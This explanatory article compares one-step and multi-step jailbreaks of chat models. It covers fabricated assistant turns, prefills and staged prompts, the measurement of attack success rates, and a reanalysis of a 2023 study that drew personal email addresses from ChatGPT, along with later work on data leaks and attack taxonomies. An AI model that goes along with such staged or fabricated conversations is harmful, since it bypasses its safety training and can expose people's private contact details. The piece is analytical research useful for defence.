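# One-step and multi-step jailbreaks: staged conversations and the chain-of-thought comparison

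## What a chat model reads, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A one-step jailbreak is contained in a single user message, while a multi-step jailbreak runs over several messages, some of which can be made up. An attacker can write both sides of a conversation, including an earlier answer in which the model seems to agree, and then add the forbidden request. A 2023 study introduced this staged form and likened it to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. There are several competing explanations of why staging works, and judging between them requires knowing what a chat model receives when someone sends it a message and how researchers decide that a jailbreak has succeeded.

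### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could follow. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, write the probability of a whole text s as the product of these single steps:

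p(s) = p(v₀) · ∏ p(vₜ | v₀, …, vₜ₋₁)

Here v₀ is the first token and vₜ is the token at position t. Each prediction depends on all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. The software can either always pick the most probable token or sample one at random according to the probabilities. With random sampling, the same input can produce a refusal on one call and an answer on the next.

A chat is a layer of formatting on top of this. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for open models, describes the procedure in its guide *Chat templates*. A program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The common roles are "system" for standing directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. A template then turns the list into one sequence and inserts control tokens, which show where each message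 begins and which role it has. These tokens are conventions, and two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong set.

At the end, the template usually adds a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If the marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. An older version of the guide, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, says that chat models have no intrinsic special handling for roles. They are trained on text in which the role labels have meaning.

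OpenAI publishes the format of its downloadable gpt-oss models. In its documentation's example, the question "What is 2 + 2?" reaches the model as a start marker, the word "user", a marker that separates label from content, the question itself and an end marker. The input then ends with another start marker and the word "assistant". The format ranks its five roles for cases where instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. An earlier assistant message therefore carries little authority as an instruction, but it is still part of the text that the model continues. OpenAI also tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning from the history once it has given a final answer, which leaves a past turn as just a label and some finished prose that is easy to imitate.

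The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces many security weaknesses in language model applications to this design, in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text as a command when it should treat it as data.

### Who writes the history

Many of the interfaces programs use to call a model (APIs) are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the exchange in their own application. To continue a conversation, the caller resends the earlier messages with the new one at the end, and the model receives only the earlier messages that the caller includes.

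The caller can therefore include text that the model never wrote. *Using the Messages API*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write their own.

Suppose a caller sends a chat model three messages in one request: a user message asking for a simple tomato soup, an assistant message recommending a pinch of cinnamon, and a user message asking how much cinnamon is too much. The caller wrote all three, including the one labeled "assistant", but the label does not record who wrote it. The model receives the messages as a single sequence, and the natural continuation is advice on quantities. In a jailbreak, an assistant message written by the caller is a fabricated assistant turn. Most uses of the ability to write assistant messages are innocent. For example, a developer may use it to restore a saved chat or show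 the model what a good answer looks like.

Providers now also offer to store the history themselves. OpenAI can store conversations and lets a caller continue from the identifier of a previous response, and Anthropic is testing threads that work similarly. Both companies still accept a history from the caller. Storing the history with the provider doesn't change what the model has to process. When a caller chains responses by identifier, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

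Someone using a chat website has less control, because the site assembles the list of messages and the person writes only the user messages. They can still type a made-up dialogue inside one message, but the invented answer then has the user label, and only its wording suggests that the assistant wrote it.

A caller who controls the list can also put an assistant message last, after the final user message. The model then continues that text instead of starting its own answer. This message is called a prefill. Anthropic uses the word only for an assistant message in the last position, and any earlier assistant message is ordinary history. In the cooking chat, the cinnamon recommendation is history, but the caller could prefill the first half of the reply about quantities.

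Prefilling began as a convenience. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping preambles, forcing an output format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. In one example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill starts the reply by saying it would be green "because", so Claude only has to supply the reason. Anthropic's newer models reject prefills, but anyone running an open model can use them by leaving off the marker that would end the last message.

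### Refusal training and its circumvention

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of it. A model with only this training will continue a harmful request as readily as a recipe. Cui and colleagues describe two further stages that developers use to change this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of well-made examples of requests and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and the developer adjusts the language model to favour answers that score highly. If the examples and rankings favour declining certain requests, the model becomes likely to refuse them.

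The knowledge behind a refused answer can survive this training. NIST notes that attackers can target these later training stages to recover capabilities that the developer tried to curb. Refusal is a learned tendency in how the model continues a text, and in a jailbreak the attacker looks for preceding text after which that tendency is weak. Some providers also run separate classifiers over inputs and outputs, so an attack that gets past the model's training may still fail against the product.

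A jailbreak is an attempt, normally by the user, to get round the restrictions on what a model may output. Prompt injection, as NIST defines it, exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. The untrusted text may come from a web page that the user never wrote. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreak", and the terms are still used loosely. Both apply when an attacker injects a jailbreak.

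### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests on which the attack obtains the forbidden output. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts goals that the attacker reached rather than attacks that worked, and an attacker may have had many attempts at each goal. The result also depends on the list of requests. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, they found questions such as how adult websites' subscription model works. No reasonable reading of a provider's rules forbids these questions, so a model that answers them has not failed.

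The judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success may be a person, another language model, or a few lines of code that search for typical refusal phrases. The choice of judge can determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the outcomes with three automatic judges. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase-matching judge, but 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one target model, the researchers read the 50 final answers that one of their scoring programs had picked out and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A phrase-matching judge counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal,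 even though they contain nothing harmful.

Better judges make errors too, and the errors need not cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The rate one should expect to see is then

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable models, each with α at 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different errors on each model. For the first model, it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. For the second, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. A reader of the published rates would wrongly conclude that the second model is safer.

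An attack's measured success rate also depends on its query budget, the number of calls to the target model that it is allowed. Suppose a researcher sends ten forbidden requests to a model, five times each. The model complies with two of the requests on the first try, complies with four more only on a later try, and refuses the last four every time. The same fifty answers give a success rate of 20% if only the first try counts, and 60% if success on any of the five tries counts.

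If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, though the attack itself is no better. This has affected published comparisons. One earlier study reported that its method beat a rival by 89% to 31% on a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. They also sampled 50 answers per request from a smaller Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak and a very high level of randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of requests. The strongest of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

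Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary level of randomness. In their baseline test, none of 50 plain requests succeeded against Llama 2 under any judge. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the stricter judge, and all of them did according to phrase matching. They take this as a sign that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% figure from phrase matching deserves little weight.

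The number of answers an attack is allowed per request can change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna, another open model, an attack that keeps rephrasing the request led one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rephrasing attack got up to 25 answers per request and the other got one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points. They had also cut its separate lines of search from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

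Counting is harder for multi-step jailbreaks. A staged prompt is one input that contains an opening message, a fabricated assistant turn and the request, so it uses one call however many messages it holds. In an interactive attack, the model answers each message and the attacker reacts to the answers, so five messages take five calls. If the attacker can go back and rephrase a message after a refusal, the conversation contains several tries, and a fair comparison gives the single-message attack the same number of calls. The formula above no longer applies to such a conversation, because each try draws on what the attacker learned from the one before.

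## The 2023 study that drew personal data from ChatGPT

The staged prompt comes from a privacy study, *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a chatbot with refusal training would still give out personal data from its training text. Li and colleagues posted it in April 2023 and published it that December in a companion volume to EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

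Earlier researchers had extracted personal data from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that only continues text, by giving it a person's name and letting it fill in the email address. By March 2023, ChatGPT usually refused such requests. It was unclear whether its refusal training had made the data unreachable or only made ChatGPT unlikely to reveal it.

The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's training data, so they chose personal data that it probably contained. Most of it came from the Enron Email Dataset, a public collection of about half a million emails from about 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They listed 88 "frequent" addresses at Enron's domain and 100 "infrequent" ones at other domains. They also took 300 phone numbers from the text of the emails. They collected another 50 professors' email addresses and 50 phone numbers from the web pages of university computer science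 departments.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest condition was a direct question, a single message that asked for a named person's email address or phone number.

The plain jailbreak began with a jailbreak preamble, an opening message that tells the model its usual rules do not apply. This one came from a Reddit post and asked ChatGPT to play a role without restrictions. After ChatGPT replied, the researchers sent the preamble, ChatGPT's real reply and the direct question together as one conversation.

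The staged prompt contained the same preamble, a reply the researchers wrote for ChatGPT in which it seems to accept the role, and the question. They also added a sentence to the question, inviting ChatGPT to guess if it did not know the answer or had ethical objections to giving it.

Li and colleagues were inspired by chain-of-thought prompting and called this a "multi-step" prompt. The name is confusing because the staged prompt takes one call to the model, while the plain jailbreak takes two, one to get ChatGPT's reply to the preamble and another to get the answer. Both conditions end with the same three kinds of message in the same order. The study therefore compares two multi-step jailbreaks. It doesn't test a one-step jailbreak, which would put the preamble and the question in a single message.

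The researchers ran the tests in March 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers, with random sampling on. A program searched each answer for anything that looked like an email address or phone number, and the researchers checked the matches against their lists. They also generated five answers per name and counted how often at least one was correct.

### What staging added

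The table shows how many names got an email address from ChatGPT, followed by how many of those addresses were correct.

| Condition | Frequent Enron (88 names) | Infrequent Enron (100 names) | Faculty (50 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0, 0 correct | 1, 0 correct | 1, 0 correct |
| Plain jailbreak | 46, 26 correct | 50, 0 correct | 10, 2 correct |
| Staged prompt | 85, 37 correct | 97, 0 correct | 48, 2 correct |
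| Staged prompt, majority vote over five answers | 83, 52 correct | 98, 0 correct | 44, 2 correct |

On the frequent Enron addresses, accuracy was 0% with the direct question, 29.55% with the plain jailbreak and 42.04% with the staged prompt. The gain of 12.5 percentage points between the two jailbreaks is uncertain because it rests on only 88 names. A rough 95% interval runs from about −2 to 27 points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. The evidence for a gain is stronger with five answers per name, where at least one answer was correct for 61.36% of names with the plain jailbreak and 79.55% with the staged prompt.

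The direct question produced no correct address in the main count, but asking it five times produced a correct answer for 7.95% of the frequent names, or seven people. ChatGPT was therefore very likely, but not certain, to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues later found the same with Llama 2.

Accuracy in these tests is the product of two quantities:

share of names answered correctly = share of names that get an address × share of those addresses that are correct

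Refusals reduce the share of names for which ChatGPT gives an address, while the share of those addresses that are correct depends on what the model has memorized or can infer. For the frequent Enron names, the plain jailbreak produced an address for 52% of names, and 57% of those addresses were correct. The staged prompt produced an address for 97% of names, and 44% of those were correct, so it yielded more correct addresses overall.

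The faculty results distinguish much more clearly between how often ChatGPT answered and how often its answers were correct. With the plain jailbreak, ChatGPT gave an address for 10 of the 50 professors, and two were correct. With the staged prompt, it gave an address for 48, and two were still correct. The formula therefore gives an overall success rate of about 4% for both prompts, from 20% × 20% for the plain jailbreak and 96% × 4% for the staged one. With five answers per name, both prompts found the correct address for seven professors.

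Staging removed refusals here without recovering more data. An attacker with the staged prompt would have had 48 addresses to check instead of 10, for the same two correct ones. The numbers are small enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement, but there is no sign of a large one. For the infrequent Enron addresses, staging nearly doubled the number of addresses that ChatGPT gave, from 50 to 97, but none was correct in either condition, even with five tries at each name.

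Li and colleagues' summary favors staging more than their results support. They wrote that the direct question and the plain jailbreak were both "incapable" of recovering personal data, but the plain jailbreak had recovered 26 frequent Enron addresses in their test. They also cited the faculty and phone results as evidence that staging can lead to more correct answers, although the number of correct answers stayed the same in both of those tests.

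ChatGPT's highest accuracy in the study, 59.09% on frequent Enron addresses, came from majority voting. The study generated five staged answers for each name and kept the most common address. When ChatGPT was shown the candidates and asked to choose, accuracy was 57.95%. These methods take five or six calls per name, and the study did not try either with the plain jailbreak. Comparing the 59.09% with the plain jailbreak's 29.55% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of staging. Neither method found more than two of the faculty addresses.

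### Memory or a good guess

Li and colleagues note in their limitations section that most of the frequent Enron addresses follow a rule, such as first name, dot, surname and company domain. A model that has learned the rule can construct an employee's address without ever having seen it. The researchers warn that producing such addresses correctly doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorised them, or that it tends to leak them when jailbroken.

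The comparison between frequent and infrequent addresses cannot show whether the model memorised addresses or guessed them. All the frequent addresses were at Enron's domain and all the infrequent ones were elsewhere, so the frequent ones were also easier to guess. The authors took the improvement from majority voting as further evidence of memorisation, but voting favours whichever address is most probable under the model. An address can be probable because it appeared many times in the training data or because it follows the company's rule for addresses.

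The study also assumed that its prompts shared no text with the data they were meant to extract. That assumption is hard to reconcile with addresses built from people's names, since each prompt contained the name.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of an answer a prompt can give away. Their basic measure, which they call a cue, is

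c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here p is the prompt and s is the personal data. LCS is the length of the longest run of consecutive characters that p and s share after both are converted to a standard form, and |s| is the length of s. The cue is 0 if the two have nothing in common and 1 if the prompt contains all of the personal data. For example, if a prompt contains the name Jane Smith and her email address begins with "janesmith", the name matches everything before the @ sign. The researchers adapted the measure to the format of emails and phone numbers.

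The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. Given a name and asked for the email address, the models answered correctly on at most 0.06% of prompts. The largest model produced 172 correct addresses this way, of which 143 were Gmail addresses where the part before the @ sign closely matched the name. When the researchers kept only prompts with a cue score below the average of 0.36, no correct addresses were left. With strong cues, the models could also reconstruct addresses that were not in their training data.

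These models are older and weaker than the ChatGPT of 2023, so their success rates do not carry over to it, but the objection still applies because the frequent Enron addresses are the kind that can be guessed from a name. ChatGPT quite possibly remembered some of them and guessed others, and the study gives no way to tell how many of each there were.

Phone numbers are a better test of memory because a model can't guess the digits from a person's name. ChatGPT produced no fully correct number in any condition. For the 300 Enron numbers, it gave a phone number for 77 names with the plain jailbreak and 101 with the staged prompt. For the 50 university numbers, the counts were 3 and 20.

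The study therefore also counted partial matches, in which at least six consecutive digits were right. All the phone numbers were ten-digit US numbers, and the matching digits were usually the area code and the next three digits. Colleagues at one institution often share those digits, so a partial match may reflect knowledge of the institution rather than the person. With five answers per name, staging the conversation raised partial matches from 2 to 16 for university numbers but lowered them from 32 to 13 for Enron numbers. A later survey, *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), nevertheless lists "personal contact numbers" among the data that multi-step jailbreaking showed ChatGPT could leak.

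The best evidence that ChatGPT had memorised Enron text is in an appendix. Li and colleagues chose 50 emails by one sender, gave ChatGPT details of each, such as the date, subject and recipient, and asked for the full text. ChatGPT reproduced three paragraphs of one long email about planning business meetings word for word, which a naming rule cannot explain.

It was a rare success, however. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which here measures the share of the original email's words that also appear in the answer. The scores were 11.60% for the direct question, 12.05% for the plain jailbreak and 12.35% for the staged prompt. Two unrelated business emails would also share some words, so scores this low are weak evidence that ChatGPT reproduced the originals. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT defends well against requests for whole emails.

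### Two changes at once

The staged prompt got more answers out of ChatGPT than the plain jailbreak did, but the study does not show why, because the researchers changed two things at once. They replaced ChatGPT's real reply with one they had written, and they added the invitation to guess.

Either change could have reduced refusals. ChatGPT's real reply to the preamble could vary between calls, while the fabricated reply always accepted the role. If a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said, a clear acceptance should make it less likely to refuse.

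The invitation to guess changes the task. A guess isn't presented as anyone's real address, and a model can produce one whether or not it knows the answer. The invitation should therefore bring many more addresses but few additional correct ones, which is what happened with the faculty names. Li and colleagues give both parts a role in their account of the method, but when they discuss example conversations, they attribute ChatGPT's greater readiness to answer to the request for random guesses.

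Separating the two effects would require testing a real reply and a fabricated one, each with and without the invitation. Li and colleagues tested only the real reply without the invitation and the fabricated reply with it. If the real reply with the invitation had produced about 48 faculty addresses, the fabricated reply would have been unnecessary. A result of about 10 would have meant that the fabricated reply accounted for most of the increase, at least in combination with the invitation.

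The appendices don't contain this test. Their only ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, concerns the recovery of whole emails. The study varied whether the question included the email's date, subject and message ID, a code unique to each email, but kept the fabricated reply and the invitation the same. ROUGE-1 was 12.35% with all three details and 13.34% without the message ID.

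Another appendix reports tests of the staged prompt on three open models with about seven billion parameters each. For the 88 frequent Enron names, none of the models gave an address when asked directly. With the staged prompt, Vicuna gave 59 addresses, of which 3 were correct, Llama 2 gave 28, of which 8 were correct, and Guanaco gave 3, all wrong. On the faculty list, each model gave between 18 and 29 addresses and got one right.

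The study did not include a test of the plain jailbreak on these models, so the improvement over the direct question could come from the preamble, the fabricated reply, the invitation or any combination of them. The results do show that the staged prompt could draw answers from models other than ChatGPT, and that most of those answers were also wrong.

### The New Bing needed no jailbreak

Li and colleagues also tested the New Bing, in which Microsoft had combined a ChatGPT model with its search engine. Between March and May 2023, they typed direct questions into its website. It gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. ChatGPT with the staged prompt had given two correct addresses and no correct phone numbers.

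On smaller samples of the Enron lists, the New Bing found 17 of 20 frequent addresses and 3 of 20 infrequent ones. The researchers also asked it to list people at a given organisation with their email addresses, without supplying any names, and it got 14 of 21 pairs right for universities and all 21 for Enron. One professor had disguised an address on a web page to keep automated programs from collecting it. The New Bing found the address and, when asked, converted it to the usual form.

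"Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT" says search probably accounts for most of this, because the New Bing suggested much the same websites as ordinary Bing. It could read a professor's address from a web page instead of remembering it. The addresses were already public, so the paper's concern is how easily someone could now collect and combine them.

In the faculty test, by contrast, ChatGPT got 46 of its 48 addresses wrong even though the staged prompt had removed nearly all the refusals, because it lacked the information and a jailbreak cannot supply it.

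### Later work on personal data

In November 2023, *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* (Iyer, 2023) reported on a preprint in which a very different attack led ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including personal information. The attack used an odd instruction that did not ask for personal data. The preprint had not yet been peer reviewed, but its results suggested that ChatGPT had memorised more data than direct questions revealed.

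Open models allow a more exact test, because researchers can see the training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. They gave each model the words that came just before each item in the original document. The version with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest version completed 2.7%. Memorisation increased with model size and length of training.

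Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on their multilingual models and got much lower rates, with the largest model reproducing 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most successes came when the preceding text already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. They conclude that earlier work overstated the privacy risk. Differences in the models, the data or the choice of items may explain why their rates were lower than the Pythia result. It is also unclear how much of the 13.6% depended on similar cues.

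Pythia and the multilingual models have no refusal training to bypass, so these rates measure memorization alone. They also depend on what the attacker starts with. An attacker who has the text before a phone number is in a much better position than one who has only a name, as Li and colleagues did.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, used the Enron emails again, with models whose training data included them. They counted all the distinct addresses and phone numbers that a model produced, real or invented, and separately counted those they found in both the original emails and the training data. Keeping the counts separate avoids the mistake of treating 48 faculty addresses as 48 leaks, though even when an address matches the training data, the model may have guessed it from a name. Extraction increased with the size of the model and with how often an item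 appeared in its training data.

Models can also be right about personal details other than contact information. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 50 kinds of personal information about 303 EU residents. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of them, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. A name alone can suggest several of these. The researchers note that accuracy held up for less common traits such as blue eyes, but acknowledge that knowledge is hard to separate from plausible inference.

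Reports about newer chatbots are harder to interpret, though some involve real phone numbers. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovene version of Guo's report for MIT Technology Review, describes an Israeli software developer who received a message in March 2026 from a stranger who wanted help with a payment app. Google's Gemini had given the stranger the developer's private number as the app's customer service line, although the developer did not work for the company and the company offered no support by WhatsApp. When Guo asked Gemini about the app, it gave her a different company's number.

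In another case from her report, a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, links the report to continuing research by one of the lab's students. ChatGPT also produced a reporter's old address and phone number, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026).

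Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT gave out old contact details while Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused. The article credits the test to MIT Technology Review, but the test closely resembles the one in Gizmodo. A handful of informal requests can't establish how often any of these chatbots gives out personal data.

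Experts told Guo that the numbers most likely came from personal data in the models' training text, though the exact mechanism was hard to establish. A chatbot with web access could also have found a number on a page, as the New Bing did. The developer's case doesn't look like a jailbreak, because a customer asked how to reach a company and Gemini answered with someone else's number.

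## How one-step and multi-step jailbreaks are told apart

Li and colleagues called their staged prompt "multi-step" although it reached ChatGPT in a single call. In their 2024 survey, Cui and colleagues turned the term into one half of a general division. They sort jailbreaks into one-step and multi-step and name five sub-types. In their three one-step sub-types, the attacker changes the prompt directly:

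- Role-playing asks the model to speak as a character or persona.
- Integration mixes the request with harmless-looking text or code to hide its purpose.
- Obfuscation disguises words that might trigger a filter, for example with misspellings, synonyms or a cipher.

They define multi-step jailbreaks as building a scenario over a series of conversations with the model, which produces the harmful content bit by bit. There are two sub-types:

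- Request contextualising divides the jailbreak into several rounds of conversation that lead to the request.
- External assistance uses another model or an outside tool to construct the jailbreak.

### Where the division strains

Neither multi-step sub-type fits that definition well. Cui and colleagues describe request contextualising as rounds of conversation between the user and ChatGPT, and they cite the 2023 privacy study for it, but ChatGPT answered that study's staged prompt only once. The survey's table prints the example as one input, with the preamble, the acceptance and the question run together. ChatGPT also didn't reveal information gradually, since its single answer either contained an email address or did not.

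The survey classes its role-playing example as one-step, although it resembles the staged prompt, which is classed as multi-step. The example is a film script in which two characters talk and the model has to write the next line, so it is also a made-up dialogue inside one input. In the script, the attacker invents a character's lines, while in the staged prompt, the attacker invents an earlier answer from the model itself. That difference may be important, but it has nothing to do with the number of steps. The staged prompt also opens by asking ChatGPT to play a role, a technique the survey lists as one-step.

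External assistance fits the distinction between one-step and multi-step jailbreaks worst. The example is a two-part attack from *MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first used chatbots' response times to infer what filters the providers were running. They then trained a language model on known jailbreaks so that it could write new ones. On average, 21.58% of queries with the new prompts succeeded, compared with 7.33% for existing prompts. A query counted as successful if the chatbot tried to answer the forbidden question, even if the answer was wrong.

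Cui and colleagues describe external assistance in their text as the discovery of hidden defences, but their table shows a second model rewording an existing jailbreak. The attacker prepares the prompt in an exchange with that second model, but the target receives only the finished prompt, in one message. From the target's side, this is a one-step jailbreak.

### Four meanings of "step"

These problems arise because "step" can mean a message in the input, a call to the target model, a stage in the attacker's preparation, or a reasoning step that the model writes in its output. Request contextualising is multi-step because it uses several messages, while external assistance is multi-step because the attacker prepares in several stages. The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting also involves reasoning steps.

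The table shows the count of each of the four for some typical attacks. The counts leave out any system message and assume every attempt works the first time.

| Attack | Messages in the final input | Calls to the target model | Stages of preparation | Reasoning steps in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | 1 | 1 | 1: write the prompt | None required |
| Staged prompt | 3 | 1 | 1: write the whole conversation | None required |
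| Interactive attack with five user messages | 9 | 5 | Varies: the attacker may plan or improvise | None required |
| Prompt rewritten by a second model | 1 | 1 | 2: write a prompt, then have it rewritten | None required |

The last call in the interactive attack contains nine messages, five from the user and four earlier answers from the model. An interactive attack with n user messages takes n calls, and its final input has 2n − 1 messages.

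Small changes in method can change where an attack falls in the table. Someone on a chat website might type the staged dialogue as one message, which reduces the message count from three to one but barely changes the wording. An attacker who tries several rewritten prompts on the target makes several calls, even though each prompt is a single message.

None of the attacks requires the model to write out any reasoning, though some models do so by default. An attacker could also ask for a long chain of reasoning in a one-message role-play prompt. The number of messages is therefore no guide to how many reasoning steps the model will produce.

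### Counting only real exchanges

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 attack methods in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They classify a jailbreak as multi-turn if the target model answers at least two of the attacker's messages, or if the attacker coordinates several conversations. They exclude single prompts that contain fabricated dialogue and attacks that the attacker prepares in advance and sends as one request.

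Both of the survey's multi-step examples would fall outside this definition. The plain jailbreak that Li and colleagues used as a comparison in the ChatGPT study would meet the minimum and count as multi-turn, because ChatGPT itself answered the preamble before it received the question. The condition they named "multi-step" would count as single-turn.

The review's formal model makes the difference precise. For a single conversation, it comes down to two lines:

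rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

qₜ is the attacker's message at turn t, Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before that turn, and V is the target model. The sign ~ means the answer rₜ is a sample from the model's possible answers. The second line adds the message and its answer to the history. In a staged prompt, the attacker writes the earlier answer instead of sampling it from V, so the model had no chance to refuse at that point.

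The formal model also allows a conversation to begin with prior context. An attacker could put a fabricated exchange there and continue with real ones, so one attack can combine both methods.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker pursues the harmful goal. In dialogue escalation, earlier messages make a later request seem natural. In strategy refinement, the attacker plans how to reach a fixed goal and may revise the plan when the model resists. In trajectory branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in one to steer the others. In session splitting, the attacker divides the goal into harmless-looking parts, requests them in separate conversations and combines the answers. One attack can belong to several of these types.

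Defenders can use the scheme to work out how much of an attack they have to see. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an escalation that is obvious from the whole conversation. With session splitting, each conversation may look harmless by itself, so the defender has to connect several. The scheme is of little use for a staged prompt, because the whole attack arrives in one call.

Some methods are hard to classify even under this stricter definition. Two reviewers labeled the 45 methods independently and agreed on 40. They disagreed mainly about whether an attacker changed strategy during the attack or only while preparing it, and about whether separate branches were coordinated.

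### Sorting by the part of the input

FAR.AI, which tests AI safeguards, needed a classification for building and testing many attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreaks into 67 components with four roles. The 23 core strategies contain the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 components strengthen an attack, such as by adding a persona, and 17 transform its content, such as by encoding it. The remaining six are follow-ups, which are fixed messages the attacker sends after the model has answered.

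They also record which part of the input each component changes: the system prompt, the message history, the main user message, the tools or the follow-up. This separates two kinds of "multi-step" attack. In one, the attacker puts a fabricated assistant turn in the message history. In the other, the attacker sends a follow-up message after a real answer.

The leaderboard also distinguishes static attacks from dynamic ones. In a dynamic attack, the attacker repeatedly queries the target and uses the results to improve the attack. An attack is static if a second model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's answers. A fixed follow-up is also static, so an attack can take several turns without adapting to anything the target says.

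Dividing attacks this way lets researchers add or remove one component and see what changes, which the 2023 study did not do for its fabricated reply. However, the number of combinations is a practical problem. Even with restrictions on which components can go together, Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million variants and tested 1,500. They left out dynamic attacks because of the cost.

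It is also not entirely clear how the fabricated turns were delivered. The classification puts earlier user and assistant messages in a separate category, but every attack in the tests is described as a single user message with optional follow-ups. If the fabricated turns were only text inside that user message, the tests did not show what happens when such a turn is labeled as an assistant message.

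Damianakis and Psounis (2026) divide attacks even more finely in *SoK*, a separate review of prompt injection. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes and 34 techniques. They label short stretches of text, so one attack can have several labels. In the staged prompt, the preamble would count as scenario framing because it gives the model a new role, and the fabricated answer would count as structural spoofing because it imitates a genuine part of the conversation.

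PIAtlas also distinguishes between faking what the assistant has already said and dictating what it says next (output coercion). A prefill would probably count as output coercion.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and found that the median template combined two classes and three techniques, which is a good reason not to force every attack into one category. Their approach is less suited to studying conversations, because they treat the arrangement of turns as part of delivery and label each message separately. They classify gradual escalation as social engineering through commitment, even though the attacker spreads it over several messages. A researcher who wants to know whether spreading an attack over several messages helps would have to record the arrangement of turns as well.

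### Other ways to divide jailbreaks

Some classifications do not use the number of messages as a main criterion. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) groups 17 methods into six categories, largely by how the attacker produced the prompt. For example, people write some prompts by hand, while other methods generate them using feedback or a specially trained model. This grouping helps estimate what an attack requires. It makes preparation central, whereas in the survey preparation is central only to the external assistance category.

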